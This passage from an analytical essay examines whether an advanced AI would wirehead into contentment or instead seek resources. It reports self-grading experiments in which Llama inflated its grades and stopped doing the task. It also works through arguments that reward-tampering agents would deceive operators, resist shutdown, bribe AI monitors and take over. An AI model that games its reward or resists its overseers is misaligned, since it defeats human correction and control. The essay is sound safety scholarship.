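Byrnes's answer depends on the agent continuing to learn. If the agent watches a video of the button, no reward follows, and the video soon loses its appeal. If it thinks about the wire, it learns how the button works, but that knowledge alone doesn't give it a new desire. This seems right, but experience wouldn't correct an agent that actually tried the wire, because it would get a huge reward and never return to the button. The agent's interest in the real button is therefore stable only as long as it never tries the wire, and an agent that experiments at random or has a careless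 operator might eventually try it.

The critic also suggests that people care about the real world because evolution, rather than each person's own learning, made them care. If so, an AI system that learned only from its own reward would lack this reason to care. Byrnes replies that evolution works partly through reward. For example, we evolved a fear of heights, and each of us then learns flexible ways of avoiding cliffs. He claims only that learning from reward doesn't by itself make an agent want reward. He doesn't claim that he or anyone else knows how to design a reward that would give a superintelligence good values.

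### Language models that grade themselves

Experiments on trained systems are starting to test parts of this dispute. Modern language models often grade their own answers during training, so researchers can let a model's own grade determine its reward and see what it does. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) did this with two fairly small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B.

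They first proved a simple result. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, an action that manipulates the measurement always pays 1, and honest work never pays more than some amount $r_{\text{task}}$ below 1. Then at every step the best value from manipulating exceeds the best value from working by at least

$$1-r_{\text{task}}$$

however much the agent cares about the future. Working now can't open up anything better later, because manipulation is always available and already pays the maximum. The proof assumes that the agent maximises measured reward, so it can't tell us whether a trained system does.

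In Africa and Ting's experiment, models classified film reviews as positive or negative, did single-digit arithmetic, or summarised news articles in one sentence. Each task had three training conditions. In the control condition, the model did not grade itself, and its reward came from an external measure of accuracy. In the "honest" condition, the model also graded itself, but the grade had no effect on the reward. In the "self-grade" condition, the grade was the reward. Each run lasted 500 rounds and used REINFORCE.

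In the self-grade condition, Llama's reward for summarisation rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed around 0.05. In the control condition, its accuracy was about 0.20. The average gap between grade and accuracy, which Africa and Ting call grade inflation, reached about 0.92 for summaries and about 0.20 for film reviews.

In the honest condition, where a high grade gained the model nothing, inflation on summaries was still about 0.55. So control of the reward accounts for roughly 0.37 of the 0.92, and the rest looks like ordinary overconfidence. Some of that remainder may instead come from how accuracy was scored. The score for summaries measures how much their wording overlaps with a reference summary, so a good summary in different words can score badly. On arithmetic and film reviews, where the right answer is clear, inflation in the honest condition was near zero or negative.

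Llama mostly abandoned the tasks once it could grade itself, while Mistral inflated its grades too but still got about 75% of the arithmetic right. Africa and Ting suggest that capable models may treat honest work and manipulation as two sources of reward and use both. This counts against the view that a system able to set its own score will lose all interest in the task.

Both sides of the training dispute can accept these results. On Turner's view, the models gave themselves high grades during training, reward followed, and the learning rule made high grades more common. This could happen without a model wanting reward or foreseeing what a high grade would do. On the opposing view, the models were beginning to learn that grades were what mattered. To distinguish between these explanations, an experiment would need a model that understood a way to raise its reward, had never been rewarded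 for using it, and had to decide whether to start.

Language models are also an imperfect test of Byrnes's account, which concerns agents that get nearly all their behaviour from reinforcement learning and never stop learning. Today's language models get most of their behaviour from imitating text. That text includes much discussion of how to exploit reward, so a language model may have learned about such exploits long before it has a chance to try one.

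### Gaming a score without becoming content

Africa and Ting distinguish wireheading from the broader category of reward hacking, which means exploiting a loophole in how designers score a system. They mention a robotic gripper that learned to place its hand between the camera and an object, so that it looked as if it were holding the object. To exploit this loophole, the gripper still had to move its arm into position every time. A system can therefore exploit a measure without ever reaching a state in which, by its own standards, there is nothing left to improve.

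METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that an interest in how a test was scored also led more capable agents to act on their surroundings rather than fall idle. This is some evidence that trained systems can become interested in the measures used to score them. It is much weaker evidence for self-induced contentment, because an agent may want to know how a test works in order to pass it, and may want to pass only as a means to something else.

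Llama's behavior on the summary task comes closer to contentment, since the model gave itself nearly full marks and stopped doing the work. But it could do this only because the experimenters had tied its reward to its grade. A superintelligence might have to break into its own reward channel, and it could anticipate the consequences first. Africa and Ting caution that larger models might resist grade inflation or exploit it more subtly. They also warn that a model aware of its situation could inflate its grades to influence whether people deploy it, even if the grades never affected its reward. Such a model would be inflating its grades to pursue a goal in the outside world.

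Testing a bigger model wouldn't necessarily show whether a superintelligent agent would wirehead. If Byrnes's critic is right, an agent can be indifferent to wireheading at one level of ability and want it at the next, so we can't infer much about a system's successor from the fact that the system leaves its reward alone today. The result may instead depend, if Byrnes is right, on whether the agent ever happened to try wireheading, and two equally intelligent systems with the same design could differ in whether they wirehead.

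## Whether a contented agent would stop seeking resources

Suppose the paperclip machine values its counter, can edit it, and has set it to the highest number it can hold. Premises 1 to 4 are true of this machine. According to Premise 5, it now has no reason to act on the world.

This would follow if the machine maximised only the current reading. But a maximiser usually adds up the readings it expects over its whole future, and the reading could fall later. Memory chips and power stations can fail, and the machine's owners can reset the counter or switch the machine off. If the machine can make any of these events less likely, it still has something to gain by acting.

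*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that the prospect of tampering with its reward later would give an agent a strong motive to preserve itself and deceive its operators. The agent could collect so much more reward after a takeover that it might pursue reward beforehand only to avoid suspicion. If this is right, an agent heading for contentment could be most dangerous before it gets there.

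### An example with interruptions

Suppose contentment is worth 1 unit a year to an agent, and each year there is a 1% chance that something ends it for good. Let $s=0.99$ be the yearly chance that it continues, and let $\gamma$ be how much each year counts compared with the year before. If the agent stays idle, its contentment is worth

$$V_{\text{idle}}=\sum_{t\ge 0}(\gamma s)^t=\frac{1}{1-\gamma s}$$

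Without discounting, $\gamma=1$ and this comes to 100 years. Alternatively, the agent can spend five years securing power supplies, spare hardware and guards, with no contentment during that time. The 1% risk continues while it works and then falls to 0.01%, so the yearly chance of continuing becomes $s'=0.9999$. This plan is worth

$$V_{\text{secure}}=\frac{(\gamma s)^5}{1-\gamma s'}$$

| How much less each year counts | Stay idle | Secure resources first | Choice |
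|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 9,510 | Acts |
| 1% | 50.3 | 89.6 | Acts |
| 5% | 16.8 | 14.7 | Stays idle |
| 10% | 9.2 | 5.6 | Stays idle |

At a discount rate of 10% a year, the agent gives up about four units in the five lost years and gains less than half a unit from the lower risk afterwards. Its preferred plan changes at a rate of about 3.6% a year.

An agent that doesn't discount future contentment would accept very poor odds. Even if it saw a 98% chance of being destroyed in the attempt, the 2% chance of success would give it more expected contentment than a quiet century. It also wouldn't stop after the first five years. If another five years of work could cut the annual risk from 0.01% to 0.001%, its expected contentment would rise from 10,000 years to almost 100,000.

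The agent with a 1% discount behaves more moderately. Once its risk is down to 0.01%, its contentment is worth about 99 units, and perfect safety would only raise that to 100. It would lose nearly five units by delaying contentment for another five-year project, so it doesn't start one. It has still taken whatever it needed for the first project, which may be more than people can spare.

These results depend heavily on the assumption that the agent goes without contentment while it works. An agent that has edited its counter can leave the counter at its maximum while it builds defences. It then loses no contentment during the five years, and even with a 10% discount it gains about 0.46 units by acting.

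An impatient agent is easier to deter, though. Defences would add only 0.46 units to the 9.2 it expects without them, so it should stay idle if building them adds more than about a 5% chance of being caught and destroyed at the start. The agent that doesn't discount the future would accept a chance of nearly 99%.

The example also assumes that a year of contentment can never be worth more than 1. If the counter has no fixed maximum, discounting gives much less protection. A counter with $n$ bits of memory can hold numbers up to $2^n-1$, so each extra bit roughly doubles the highest possible reading. If the agent can add one bit a year and each year counts 10% less than the one before, next year's reading is still worth about 1.8 times this year's. The agent then has a reason to acquire memory even if nothing threatens it.

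### Cohen, Hutter and Osborne's six assumptions

In *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) warned that reinforcement learning gives an agent an incentive to gain power so that it can intervene in its own reward. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) developed this into an argument about an idealised agent that learns its goal from what it observes.

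Michael Cohen and his coauthors imagine a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. Everything the agent has seen so far fits two hypotheses, that its reward is the number on the box or that its reward is the number the camera sees. Cohen explains the assumptions the argument depends on in a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*.

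1. The agent forms hypotheses about its environment, including where its reward comes from, at least as well as a person would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information.
3. It doesn't start out regarding the box hypothesis as vastly more plausible than the camera hypothesis.
4. Experiments are cheap.
5. Some course of action open to it would let it take over the world.
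6. It can beat a less capable opponent at any game that it is possible to win.

Given the first four assumptions, the agent will test whether its reward depends on the number on the box or the number the camera sees. It can put a piece of paper with a different number between the box and the camera. Its reward then matches the number on the paper, which refutes the box hypothesis, and from then on the agent tries to maximise the number the camera sees. This part of the argument supports a version of Premise 2, that the agent ultimately values its measure of success.

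The last two assumptions bear on Premise 5. People would object to an agent that shows its camera a card reading 1 and would try to switch it off, so the agent does best if it first makes sure that no one can interfere. Cohen and Hutter write in *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback* (The Conversation) that the agent can always use more energy to reduce the risk of something damaging the camera, such as an asteroid or a meddling human. The agent would then compete with us for all the usable energy on Earth.

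Confining the agent may not stop it from seeking resources. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) argues that an agent with a badly specified goal has an incentive to disrupt its environment, since it can modify or dismantle almost anything for resources. A sufficiently powerful agent could get around restrictions by directing people, building tools to act for it, or taking apart physical barriers.

The interviewer asked Cohen why an agent able to build a defence against comets would take over the world when it could surely change a line of its own code, which seems far easier. Cohen answered that the agent would have to do both, because if it only set a memory cell to its maximum, it would expect someone to shut it down the next day. It might edit the cell first, but people could then still stop it.

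The agent could even more easily edit its own forecasts so that they always showed a 100% chance of survival. But it has to decide whether to do this using its present forecasts, which predict that the edit would not keep people away from the switch. When the interviewer asked whether the agent could forget its low rewards, Cohen similarly answered that no hypothesis that fits the agent's past observations predicts that forgetting would increase its rewards.

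### Where the argument can fail

Cohen describes several agents for which one of the assumptions fails, the simplest being a chess program. "I get reward for winning" is a much simpler hypothesis than "I am on Earth, inside a computer that evaluates a chess game and sends me a number", so the program would never test the second one. For a system that already has to model computers, cameras and people for its work, the second hypothesis would add much less complexity.

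Someone might try to teach the agent that covering the camera earns no reward, by covering it during training and pressing a button that cancels the reward. Cohen replied that the camera hypothesis would then become "reward is what the camera sees unless someone presses the button", which also fits the data. He thought that many such complications might eventually make the hypothesis too implausible for the agent to consider, and said he would like to see people study this.

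A short horizon also weakens the argument. If the agent cares only about its next five rewards, a single experiment uses up much of its horizon, and no one can take over the world in five steps. An agent that cares only about the next hour is probably safe for the same reason. But if a clock tells the agent when the hour is over, Cohen thinks we should ask how long it would take to break the clock, which may be much less time than it would take to take over the world.

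Cohen has also designed a pessimistic agent for which the second assumption fails. It considers many hypotheses that fit its experience and judges each plan by the worst outcome any of them predicts. Some hypothesis will predict disaster for almost any radically new plan, such as seizing the world's energy, so the agent avoids such plans. When every option looks bad, it asks a human to act for it.

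Critics object more fundamentally that an agent can investigate where its reward comes from without wanting reward. Someone who plays video games for fun may work hard for a high score but have no interest in getting one by cheating. Cohen answers that an agent that meets one unfamiliar game after another has to treat *some* observation as evidence of what it should be trying to do, and it can interfere with that observation. He thinks the agent will behave much the same whatever its deeper reasons for pursuing the score.

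This answer seems too quick. The player also treats the score as evidence of success, but only as long as nobody has tampered with it. An agent with that attitude would put paper in front of the camera only to find out what happens, and it could learn that the camera is easy to fool. Whether trained agents have this attitude is an open question. But if an agent does want the reading itself and cares about a long enough future, the inference from tampering to self-defence seems sound.

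The claim that the agent would want *all* the energy on Earth is less secure. Cohen says that an agent almost certain of perfect reward forever would become wary of doing things that no one has done before, such as breaking apart the computer it runs on, because they might go wrong. The same caution should apply to dismantling a planet to build comet defences, which is also unprecedented. At some point the next project may add more risk than it removes, and the agent should then stop expanding. That wouldn't protect people if the agent stopped only after making sure they couldn't interfere.

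By the same reasoning, Cohen doubts that an agent too weak to take over the world would do anything that looks bad, since people would switch it off. We could therefore infer little from its good behaviour about what it would do with more power. He also doubts that we could rely on other AI systems to guard it. If they also want reward, a much more capable agent could offer them maximal reward forever in return for their silence, and they would have no reason to refuse.

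### Which kinds of contentment need defending

An agent that edits the counter can still perceive and plan, so it can watch for threats and respond to them. Cohen's argument therefore applies most directly to this kind of agent.

An agent that falsifies its inputs has a harder time protecting itself, because while its cameras show a full warehouse, it can't see someone coming to unplug it. If it cares about the future, it should secure itself before it starts, leave automatic guards in place, or fake only the part of its input that carries the reward. It may therefore look idle only after it has taken dangerous steps to secure itself.

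What an agent does after rewriting its goal depends largely on the value its new goal assigns to being switched off. Everitt and colleagues left open whether such an agent would try only to survive or wouldn't care about being shut down. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) suggests what might decide this. It considers an idealised agent that knows its environment exactly and for which death counts as a reward of 0 unless its designers specify another number. Adding the same constant to every reward normally doesn't change an agent's choices, but in this model it does, because the value of death stays at 0.

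Death is equivalent to a reward of 0 for this agent, so it is the worst possible outcome if rewards run from 0 to 1 and the best if they run from −1 to 0. If the chess agent installs a function that always returns 1, it would lose its perfect score by being switched off, so it should defend itself. If its scale ran from −1 to 0 and it installed a function that always returns 0, it would also have a perfect score but would lose nothing by being switched off.

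A designer could use the second scale to make a wireheaded agent harmless, but the agent would then have a reason to destroy itself whenever it expected less than a perfect score. It is also unclear what number, if any, a *trained* system would attach to being switched off.

An agent that has stopped wanting anything has no reason to resist if its owners give it a new goal. But it must have had a motive for deleting its old one. If it thought unmet wants were bad in themselves, it could foresee that its owners might give it new wants afterwards. It would then have the same reason as the agent in the interruption example to first spend five years making sure that no one could restart it. Deleting its goal would make the agent harmless, but any defenses it had built might still be working.

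So Premise 5 is most plausible for an agent that reaches one of these states without having planned for it. The rats that gave up food for the electric current did nothing to keep the current coming, even though starving would also have ended it. Simple learning rules have the same limitation. Once a system trained with REINFORCE receives a reward of 1 whatever it does, its average reward climbs to 1, no action does better than average, and it stops learning. It then goes on doing roughly what it was doing when it found the hack, so it will build defenses only if it was already in the habit of building them.

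### Hackable rewards as a safety valve

One proposal is that easily hacked rewards would act as a safety mechanism. On this view, a fully developed superintelligence might defend its contentment, but to get that far it would have to pass up every chance to hack its own reward. If the reward is easy to hack, the system will probably hack it while still fairly weak, and then it has no use for greater intelligence.

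Safety research that makes rewards harder to tamper with, or makes AI systems uninterested in tampering, could keep a system from settling into self-induced contentment and so allow it to become far more capable. If its designers have not also made its goals safe, moderate progress in safety might be more dangerous than very little. The proposal compares reward security to cryptography, in which it is easy to design a code that you can't break yourself but hard to design one that nobody else can break. A slightly superhuman system might get through a barrier that had stopped every weaker system.

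Critics reply that self-induced contentment would protect us only until developers found a way to prevent it. Companies want AI systems that do useful work, so if a system hacks its reward and stops working, its developers will secure the reward channel and try again, with or without safety researchers' help. They can continue until a system either has no interest in its reward channel or is clever enough to hack it and keep them out. Even if one superintelligence did disable itself, it would leave behind everything needed to build another, perhaps within weeks.

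Whether self-induced contentment would stop a system from seeking resources depends on the system's time horizon and abilities at that point. Suppose a system values the flow of current in one particular wire. If it cares only about the next few seconds, it might send a huge current through the wire and burn itself out. If it cares about the long run, it will want to collect as much energy as possible and feed it through the wire slowly. A system that can write programs but can't yet modify itself could also create a helper that values the same current. If the first system later destroyed itself, the helper might retrieve its circuit boards from the bin and protect them.

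The valve may well explain some future failures in which a weak system finds a shortcut and becomes useless. But it is a poor safety measure, because it works best on systems too weak to be very dangerous, and developers have good reason to remove it. The warning about safety research is more persuasive, because a barrier around the reward doesn't change the system's goal, and a system strong enough to get past the barrier may also be strong enough to defend its access to the reward.

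### Satisfying preferences that are cheap to meet

Developers could also give an AI system the contentment it wants before the system tries to take it. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* proposes this for systems that want something unintended but easy to provide, such as a high score for each task. It compares such preferences to hunger, which isn't a noble motive but is compatible with being a good person. Most people would steal if they had no other way to eat, so stable societies try to make sure people can get food without stealing.

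In the essay's main example, a system called Alex wants a reward of 1 for each task, and it wouldn't trade a guaranteed 1 for anything with more than a 1% chance of 0. Developers can give Alex this reward by using it to update a copy of Alex that they never deploy, which Alex doesn't mind. They do this after every task unless they catch Alex undermining their control, and they add a small bonus for good work. Alex then has a lot to lose by rebelling and very little to gain.

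To find the right payment, developers would look for one that the system values about as much as a 99% chance of the cheap thing it wants most. If $U$ is that fraction and $c$ is how confident the system is that its developers will keep paying, it has no reason to attempt a takeover unless its chance of success is above

$$p=U\,c$$

With $U=0.99$ and $c=0.9$, the agent would need a chance of more than about 89%. If it trusted its developers only half the time, a chance just under 50% would be enough. The essay therefore emphasizes honesty and says developers should keep their promises even in experiments.

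Satisfying Alex could also improve its work. A system that no longer needs to pursue a higher score may pay more attention to what people want from it, especially on tasks whose results they can't check. But it might also put in less effort and give up after a few failed attempts. Some of the proposal's reviewers saw no reason Alex would become less useful, while others thought the loss of usefulness would almost certainly make the plan fail.

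Redwood Research thinks the hardest problem is finding out what a system wants. The essay describes trying the procedure on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's language model, with offers that included a $50 donation to charity. The model generally denied having preferences of this kind. In one of two trials it reluctantly chose the donation, and the author paid it. The denials might mean that the model had no such preferences, or that it thought admitting to them would look bad.

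A more serious danger is that satisfying a system's easily satisfied preferences could leave the harder ones to drive its behaviour. If 90% of its unintended motivation is a wish for high scores and 10% is a wish for power, giving it high scores leaves the wish for power as nearly all of what remains. Similarly, a government that feeds people determined to overthrow it may only give them more time to organise. (A system that still values the scores it is given would at least be more careful not to get caught.) But a system whose easily satisfied preferences are already met is harder for an outsider to bribe, which would partly answer Cohen's worry about AI guards.

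The proposal suits systems like the impatient agent in the interruption example, which care about little beyond the reward for the present task. An agent that wants a thousand years of reward would regard its developers as another risk, since they might change their minds or go out of business. The developers could lower the agent's risk of interruption by treating it well, but the agent might lower that risk further by replacing them.

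The essay itself warns that the approach doesn't scale to AI systems vastly more powerful than humanity. Under the formula, $p$ can't exceed 1 however generous and trustworthy the developers are, and it can't exceed 0.99 if they offer 99% of what the system wants. A superintelligence might put its chance of success above 0.99.

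## Whether the argument needs expected-utility maximisation

Premise 4 is that the agent picks the option with the best expected result by its own measure. The usual reason for expecting this is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s. The theorem applies to agents whose preferences between lotteries obey four axioms. A lottery is any list of outcomes with a probability for each.

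1. Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
2. Transitivity: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then it likes A at least as much as C.
3. Continuity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to it as B.
4. Independence: if it prefers A to B, it also prefers a coin toss between A and C to a coin toss between B and C, whatever C is. The same holds for any other odds.

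Then there is a utility function $u$ such that the agent prefers lottery $L$ to lottery $M$ exactly when

$$\sum_o L(o)\,u(o)>\sum_o M(o)\,u(o)$$

The function is unique except for its zero point and its unit, much as a temperature can be in Celsius or Fahrenheit.

The axioms restrict little beyond how an agent's preferences fit together. A machine can obey them whether it ranks outcomes by the number of paperclips or by the reading on its paperclip counter. A machine that is indifferent between all outcomes also obeys them, because its utility function is constant. An agent can therefore be coherent whether it has stopped wanting anything or would do almost anything to avoid that state.

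The theorem doesn't settle how to judge a change of utility function either. Describe each outcome as a pair $(x,v)$, where $x$ is what happens in the world and $v$ is the utility function the agent has by then. Two agents might value these pairs as follows:

$$U_1(x,v)=u_{\text{now}}(x)\qquad\qquad U_2(x,v)=v(x)$$

The first agent applies the current-goals test, so it refuses to make itself content. The second is hedonistic in Everitt and colleagues' sense, so it looks for a goal that is already met. Both still maximise expected utility and obey all four axioms.

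To compare its satisfaction before and after a rewrite, the second agent also needs a common scale for the old and new utility functions, which the theorem doesn't supply. In the earlier example, the hedonistic machine rewrote its goal because the new function returned 1 and the old one only 0.8. But the unit of a utility function is arbitrary. Multiplying the old function by ten leaves the preferences about paperclips unchanged, but the function now returns 8, so the machine should keep its goal. Everitt and colleagues set a common scale by confining utility to the range from 0 to 1, which is natural for a reward register with a fixed maximum but much less natural for an agent that just wants paperclips.

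### Choosing what to want

Philosophers face the same difficulty with human agents. In *The Desire Machine*, Forrester (2024) imagines minor neurosurgery that makes you desire everything that actually happens. Unlike someone in Nozick's experience machine, you return to the real world and see it accurately. You are never frustrated again, but because you approve of everything, you have no motive to change anything and you sink into lethargy. This is the goal-rewriting route to contentment, and it leads to the inactivity that Premise 5 predicts.

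Forrester asks whether the operation would be good for you, which isn't quite the same as whether you would choose it. One familiar way to answer is to judge a change of desire by the desires you have beforehand. By that standard the operation looks terrible, but so does nearly every other change of desire. Wanting something tends to make you bring it about, so if you stop wanting it, it becomes less likely, which is a loss judged by your present desires. By this standard, a child who wants to be an astronaut makes a mistake by growing out of it.

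This is a good objection to the standard as a guide to human life, but a poor one to a prediction about machines. Omohundro and Bostrom claimed that a machine would keep its first goal, not that the goal would be worth keeping. Also, children mostly don't *choose* to stop wanting to be astronauts, so their growing up doesn't show what an agent with full control over its desires would do.

An agent's present desires don't always give it a reason to resist changing them, either. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, describes an agent with two buttons whose only goal is to press the left one as often as possible. Pressing left makes it want only to press right, and pressing right makes it want only to press left. If it never presses left, it keeps its goal but gets no left presses. If it presses left, it will then want to press right, which restores its original goal, so it gets five left presses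 in ten rounds.

Suppose instead that we judge a change by the desires you have afterwards. Each desire then favours the life in which you have it, whether it is a desire to go to Mars or to take up woodworking. Woodworking is easier, so it seems reasonable to break the tie by choosing the desire you are more likely to satisfy. But by that rule, desires that are already satisfied are best of all, and you should have the operation. Forrester calls this a slippery slope, and it is about the best philosophical argument anyone has given for the Lebowski theorem. A machine would follow it only if it cared about having satisfied desires, whatever those desires were.

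A compromise is to allow changes that make your desires more coherent, such as giving up a desire for something you know is impossible. On this view, the operation would be too abrupt to count as a coherent extension of what you want now. Forrester replies that an adult's desires aren't a more coherent version of a five-year-old's, and that someone with no desires is perfectly coherent. If coherence were all that mattered, an agent could delete its goal and have no grounds to criticise itself.

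Forrester's own solution is that desires can be right or wrong about what is worth wanting, and that satisfying a more fitting desire does you more good. Suppose you now have 40 satisfied desires with an average fittingness of 0.8, and would have 100 with an average of 0.2 after the operation. Your well-being would fall from 32 to 20. This explains why the operation seems pitiable, but only by relying on a standard that doesn't come from the agent's own desires. A paperclip machine could understand that standard and still have no interest in its own well-being.

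### Agents that settle for enough

Omohundro predicted that agents would maximise expected utility because others could exploit any that didn't. For example, an agent that prefers staples to clips, clips to wire and wire to staples will pay a little for each swap and end up with the item it started with. Some writers infer that training or competition will eliminate all agents except maximisers. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, assumes expected-utility maximisation but is sceptical of that inference. That doubt is a reason to examine the argument without assuming maximisation.

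Suppose a satisficer accepts any plan with an expected yield of at least 300 paperclips. Its warehouse already holds 500, and there is a 1% chance that a fire will destroy them all. Doing nothing has an expected yield of 495, which meets its threshold, so the machine can stop working. This may be the most believable contented machine so far, but its contentment isn't self-induced, because the clips are real and it hasn't edited its counter, faked its camera feed or rewritten its goal.

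The satisficer is also allowed to rest but not required to. Building a factory that makes 900,000 clips meets its standard, and so does building a separate maximiser that is expected to make a billion. If it picks at random between resting and these two plans, it builds the maximiser a third of the time. It could also turn itself into a maximiser by deleting the rule that ends its search once a plan is good enough. Goal preservation doesn't prevent this, because the maximiser would exceed the satisficer's current standard.

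A designer might tell the machine to choose the acceptable plan that takes the least effort. That works here, because doing nothing takes no effort. But if the standard is a 99.9% chance of having at least 300 clips, doing nothing fails, because the chance of a fire is 1%. Sprinklers might be enough, but if the machine already has the code for a maximiser, running it might take less effort than installing them. The maximiser would then guard the warehouse very thoroughly. An upper limit on the number of clips would help, though it wouldn't rule out a maximiser that keeps exactly 500 clips as safe as possible.

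If the warehouse is empty, the outcome again depends on Premise 2. A satisficer whose standard concerns real clips has to make some. One whose standard concerns the counter may edit the counter or run the factory, since running the factory would also raise the reading well past 300. A maximiser that values the reading has to edit the counter, but a satisficer has no particular reason to prefer that option. Giving up Premise 4 in this way therefore makes it easier to explain why an agent would be idle, but harder to predict that it would wirehead.

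### Agents with gaps or changes in what they want

Completeness is probably the least compelling of the four axioms. An agent might have no preference between two options without being indifferent, and we can tell the difference by improving one option slightly. If the agent were indifferent between running the factory and editing its counter, it would prefer whichever option came with one extra clip, but if it can't rank them, it would still have no preference.

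We can describe such an agent with several utility functions, where it prefers one option to another only if every function ranks that option higher. Suppose one function depends on the number of clips and the other on the counter's reading. With the figures used earlier, the factory plan scores higher on the first and the edit scores higher on the second, so the agent has no preference between them and may do either.

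Someone could try to exploit the agent by getting it to swap the factory plan for the edit, and then the edit for a worse factory that makes 800,000 clips, leaving it worse off by both functions than under the original plan. The agent can protect itself by refusing anything worse than an option it has already given up. Its choices then depend on its past, unlike those of Tarsney's maximisers, but it needn't lose anything. It still has no reason to prefer contentment.

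The case for wireheading is stronger if the agent has no stable utility function. Suppose that each day a machine has a 90% chance of wanting clips and a 10% chance of wanting a high counter. On a counter day it can permanently rewrite its goal so that only the counter matters. On clip days it can build a lock to prevent this, which takes ten days. The chance that it finishes before the first counter day is $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%. It will therefore probably end up wireheading, even though it rarely wants to, because the change is quicker to make than to prevent. The argument needs only a weak version of Premise 2, but the machine must still want the counter sometimes. If it wanted staples on those days instead, it would probably end up making staples.

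### How strong the opposing expectation is

If maximisation doesn't imply contentment, it may not imply a drive to acquire resources either. Gallow tests this with an imaginary superintelligence called Sia, whose desires we don't know. Gallow represents Sia's desires by assigning a random value to each possible course of history. The values are independent and have the same average, and each is as likely to fall above it as below. Gallow then asks which choices Sia is more likely to make than we would expect by chance.

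In a one-off choice between two acts, there is no bias at all. With three or more, and values drawn from a normal distribution (the familiar bell curve), Sia is more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. The spread of the values an act might have for her is proportional to

$$\sqrt{\sum_W P_A(W)^2}$$

where $P_A(W)$ is the probability of history $W$ if she does $A$. This is 1 for an act with a certain result and about 0.71 for an even chance of two results. A gamble averages out good and bad histories, so it is less likely to be the best option (and also less likely to be the worst).

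Sia is also biased towards keeping her desires. Suppose she can choose between prizes *a* and *b* if she keeps them, but will certainly choose *a* if she changes them. There are then three possible histories, and she keeps her desires in two of them. If the values she presently assigns to all three come from the same distribution, then two times out of three the best history is one in which she keeps her desires. For similar reasons, she favours choices that leave her more choices later.

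These biases affect whether Sia would choose contentment. Suppose she can either keep her desires and choose from nine futures, or make herself content, which leads to a single idle future. If the values she assigns to the ten futures are random, the idle one is best only 10% of the time. But a superintelligence that does nothing might leave the world more predictable than one that acts, and the bias against leaving things to chance would then favour idleness. Gallow doesn't claim to know how such biases balance in real decisions.

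Gallow finds no general bias towards the other items on Bostrom's list, such as survival, better technology and resources. Sia's bias towards options that leave her further choices can even endanger her. Suppose she can either take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette and, if she survives, face the same choice again. Most of her possible long-term plans begin with playing, so if she picks one plan at the start and sticks to it, she will probably play.

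Gallow shows that Sia is equally likely to prefer either of any two complete plans, but critics think instrumental convergence is about how many of the good plans start the same way. Suppose there are 100 plans and 99 of them begin with building better tools. Any two plans might be equally likely to come out ahead, but the best plan would still begin with better tools 99% of the time. Critics also object that similar histories should have similar values. For example, an agent that likes a world with a million paperclips will probably like one with a million and one.

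### When power is worth having

Tarsney represents an agent's position by the set of lotteries over outcomes that it can bring about. One position offers more power than another if its set contains everything in the other set and more. A maximiser with random goals is then more likely to choose the more powerful position, since it loses nothing and might gain. If the larger set extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, every maximiser with any preferences at all chooses it. Survival usually counts as more power in this sense, because a living agent can still do nothing, which is a dead agent's only option.

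Gallow warned that some definitions of power make it trivially true that power is useful. Tarsney answers that the results aren't trivial, because they also imply that an agent may run risks to gain power. But he concedes that real choices are rarely that simple, since most open some possibilities and close others. He proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what an agent with unknown goals is likely to choose.

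His proof compares two kinds of power. With four possible outcomes, the first lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving each of the others with a 1/3 chance. The second lets it raise the chance of one outcome to 1/2, leaving each of the others with a 1/6 chance.

| Agent | Rule out one outcome | Favour one outcome | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: three outcomes are worth 1 and one is worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 | Rule out |
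| Hard to please: one outcome is worth 1 and three are worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 | Favour |

An agent near contentment, like the easy-to-please agent, mainly wants the power to prevent a few bad outcomes. This is consistent with the interruption example, in which the agent spends five years on defences.

The result matters less for an agent with a good chance of absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No maximiser can do better than that, and coming close to it is nearly as good. Tarsney therefore expects most maximisers to find absolute power tempting, unless seeking it has major downsides or they can expect something very good without it. The second exception might apply to a contented agent. If it already expects a utility of 0.95 out of 1, and failure would leave it with 0, it should gamble on absolute power only if its chance of success is above 95%.

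Two of Tarsney's assumptions limit how far his results apply to self-modification. His agents are certain that their utility functions won't change, and he gives no weight to functions that value every outcome equally, because an agent with such a function has, in effect, no final goals. The second assumption excludes the agent that the chess program became when it rewrote its goal. Tarsney also doesn't claim that real AI systems will have random goals, and he leaves open that they might be averse to seeking power.

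### From useful to catastrophic

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) separates three claims that people often merge. The weakest is that power would help agents with many different goals. A stronger claim is that such agents would pursue power. The strongest is that they would pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. He says money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. He argues that no leading defence of instrumental convergence establishes the strongest claim.

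Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, disputes an earlier step in Bostrom's argument. The argument needs the claim that acquiring extreme amounts of resources *promotes* almost any goal, and Sharadin argues that the main philosophical accounts of promotion don't support this.

One defence that Thorstad examines is based on training failures, such as the system that collected useless keys. He objects that these failures involve minor errors or very simple systems. When he told the language model GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer quickly, it refused to consider infecting everyone with tumours to speed up its research. This is some evidence that language models interpret such instructions sensibly, but much weaker evidence about their motives, since a system can answer a moral question correctly without acting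 on the answer.

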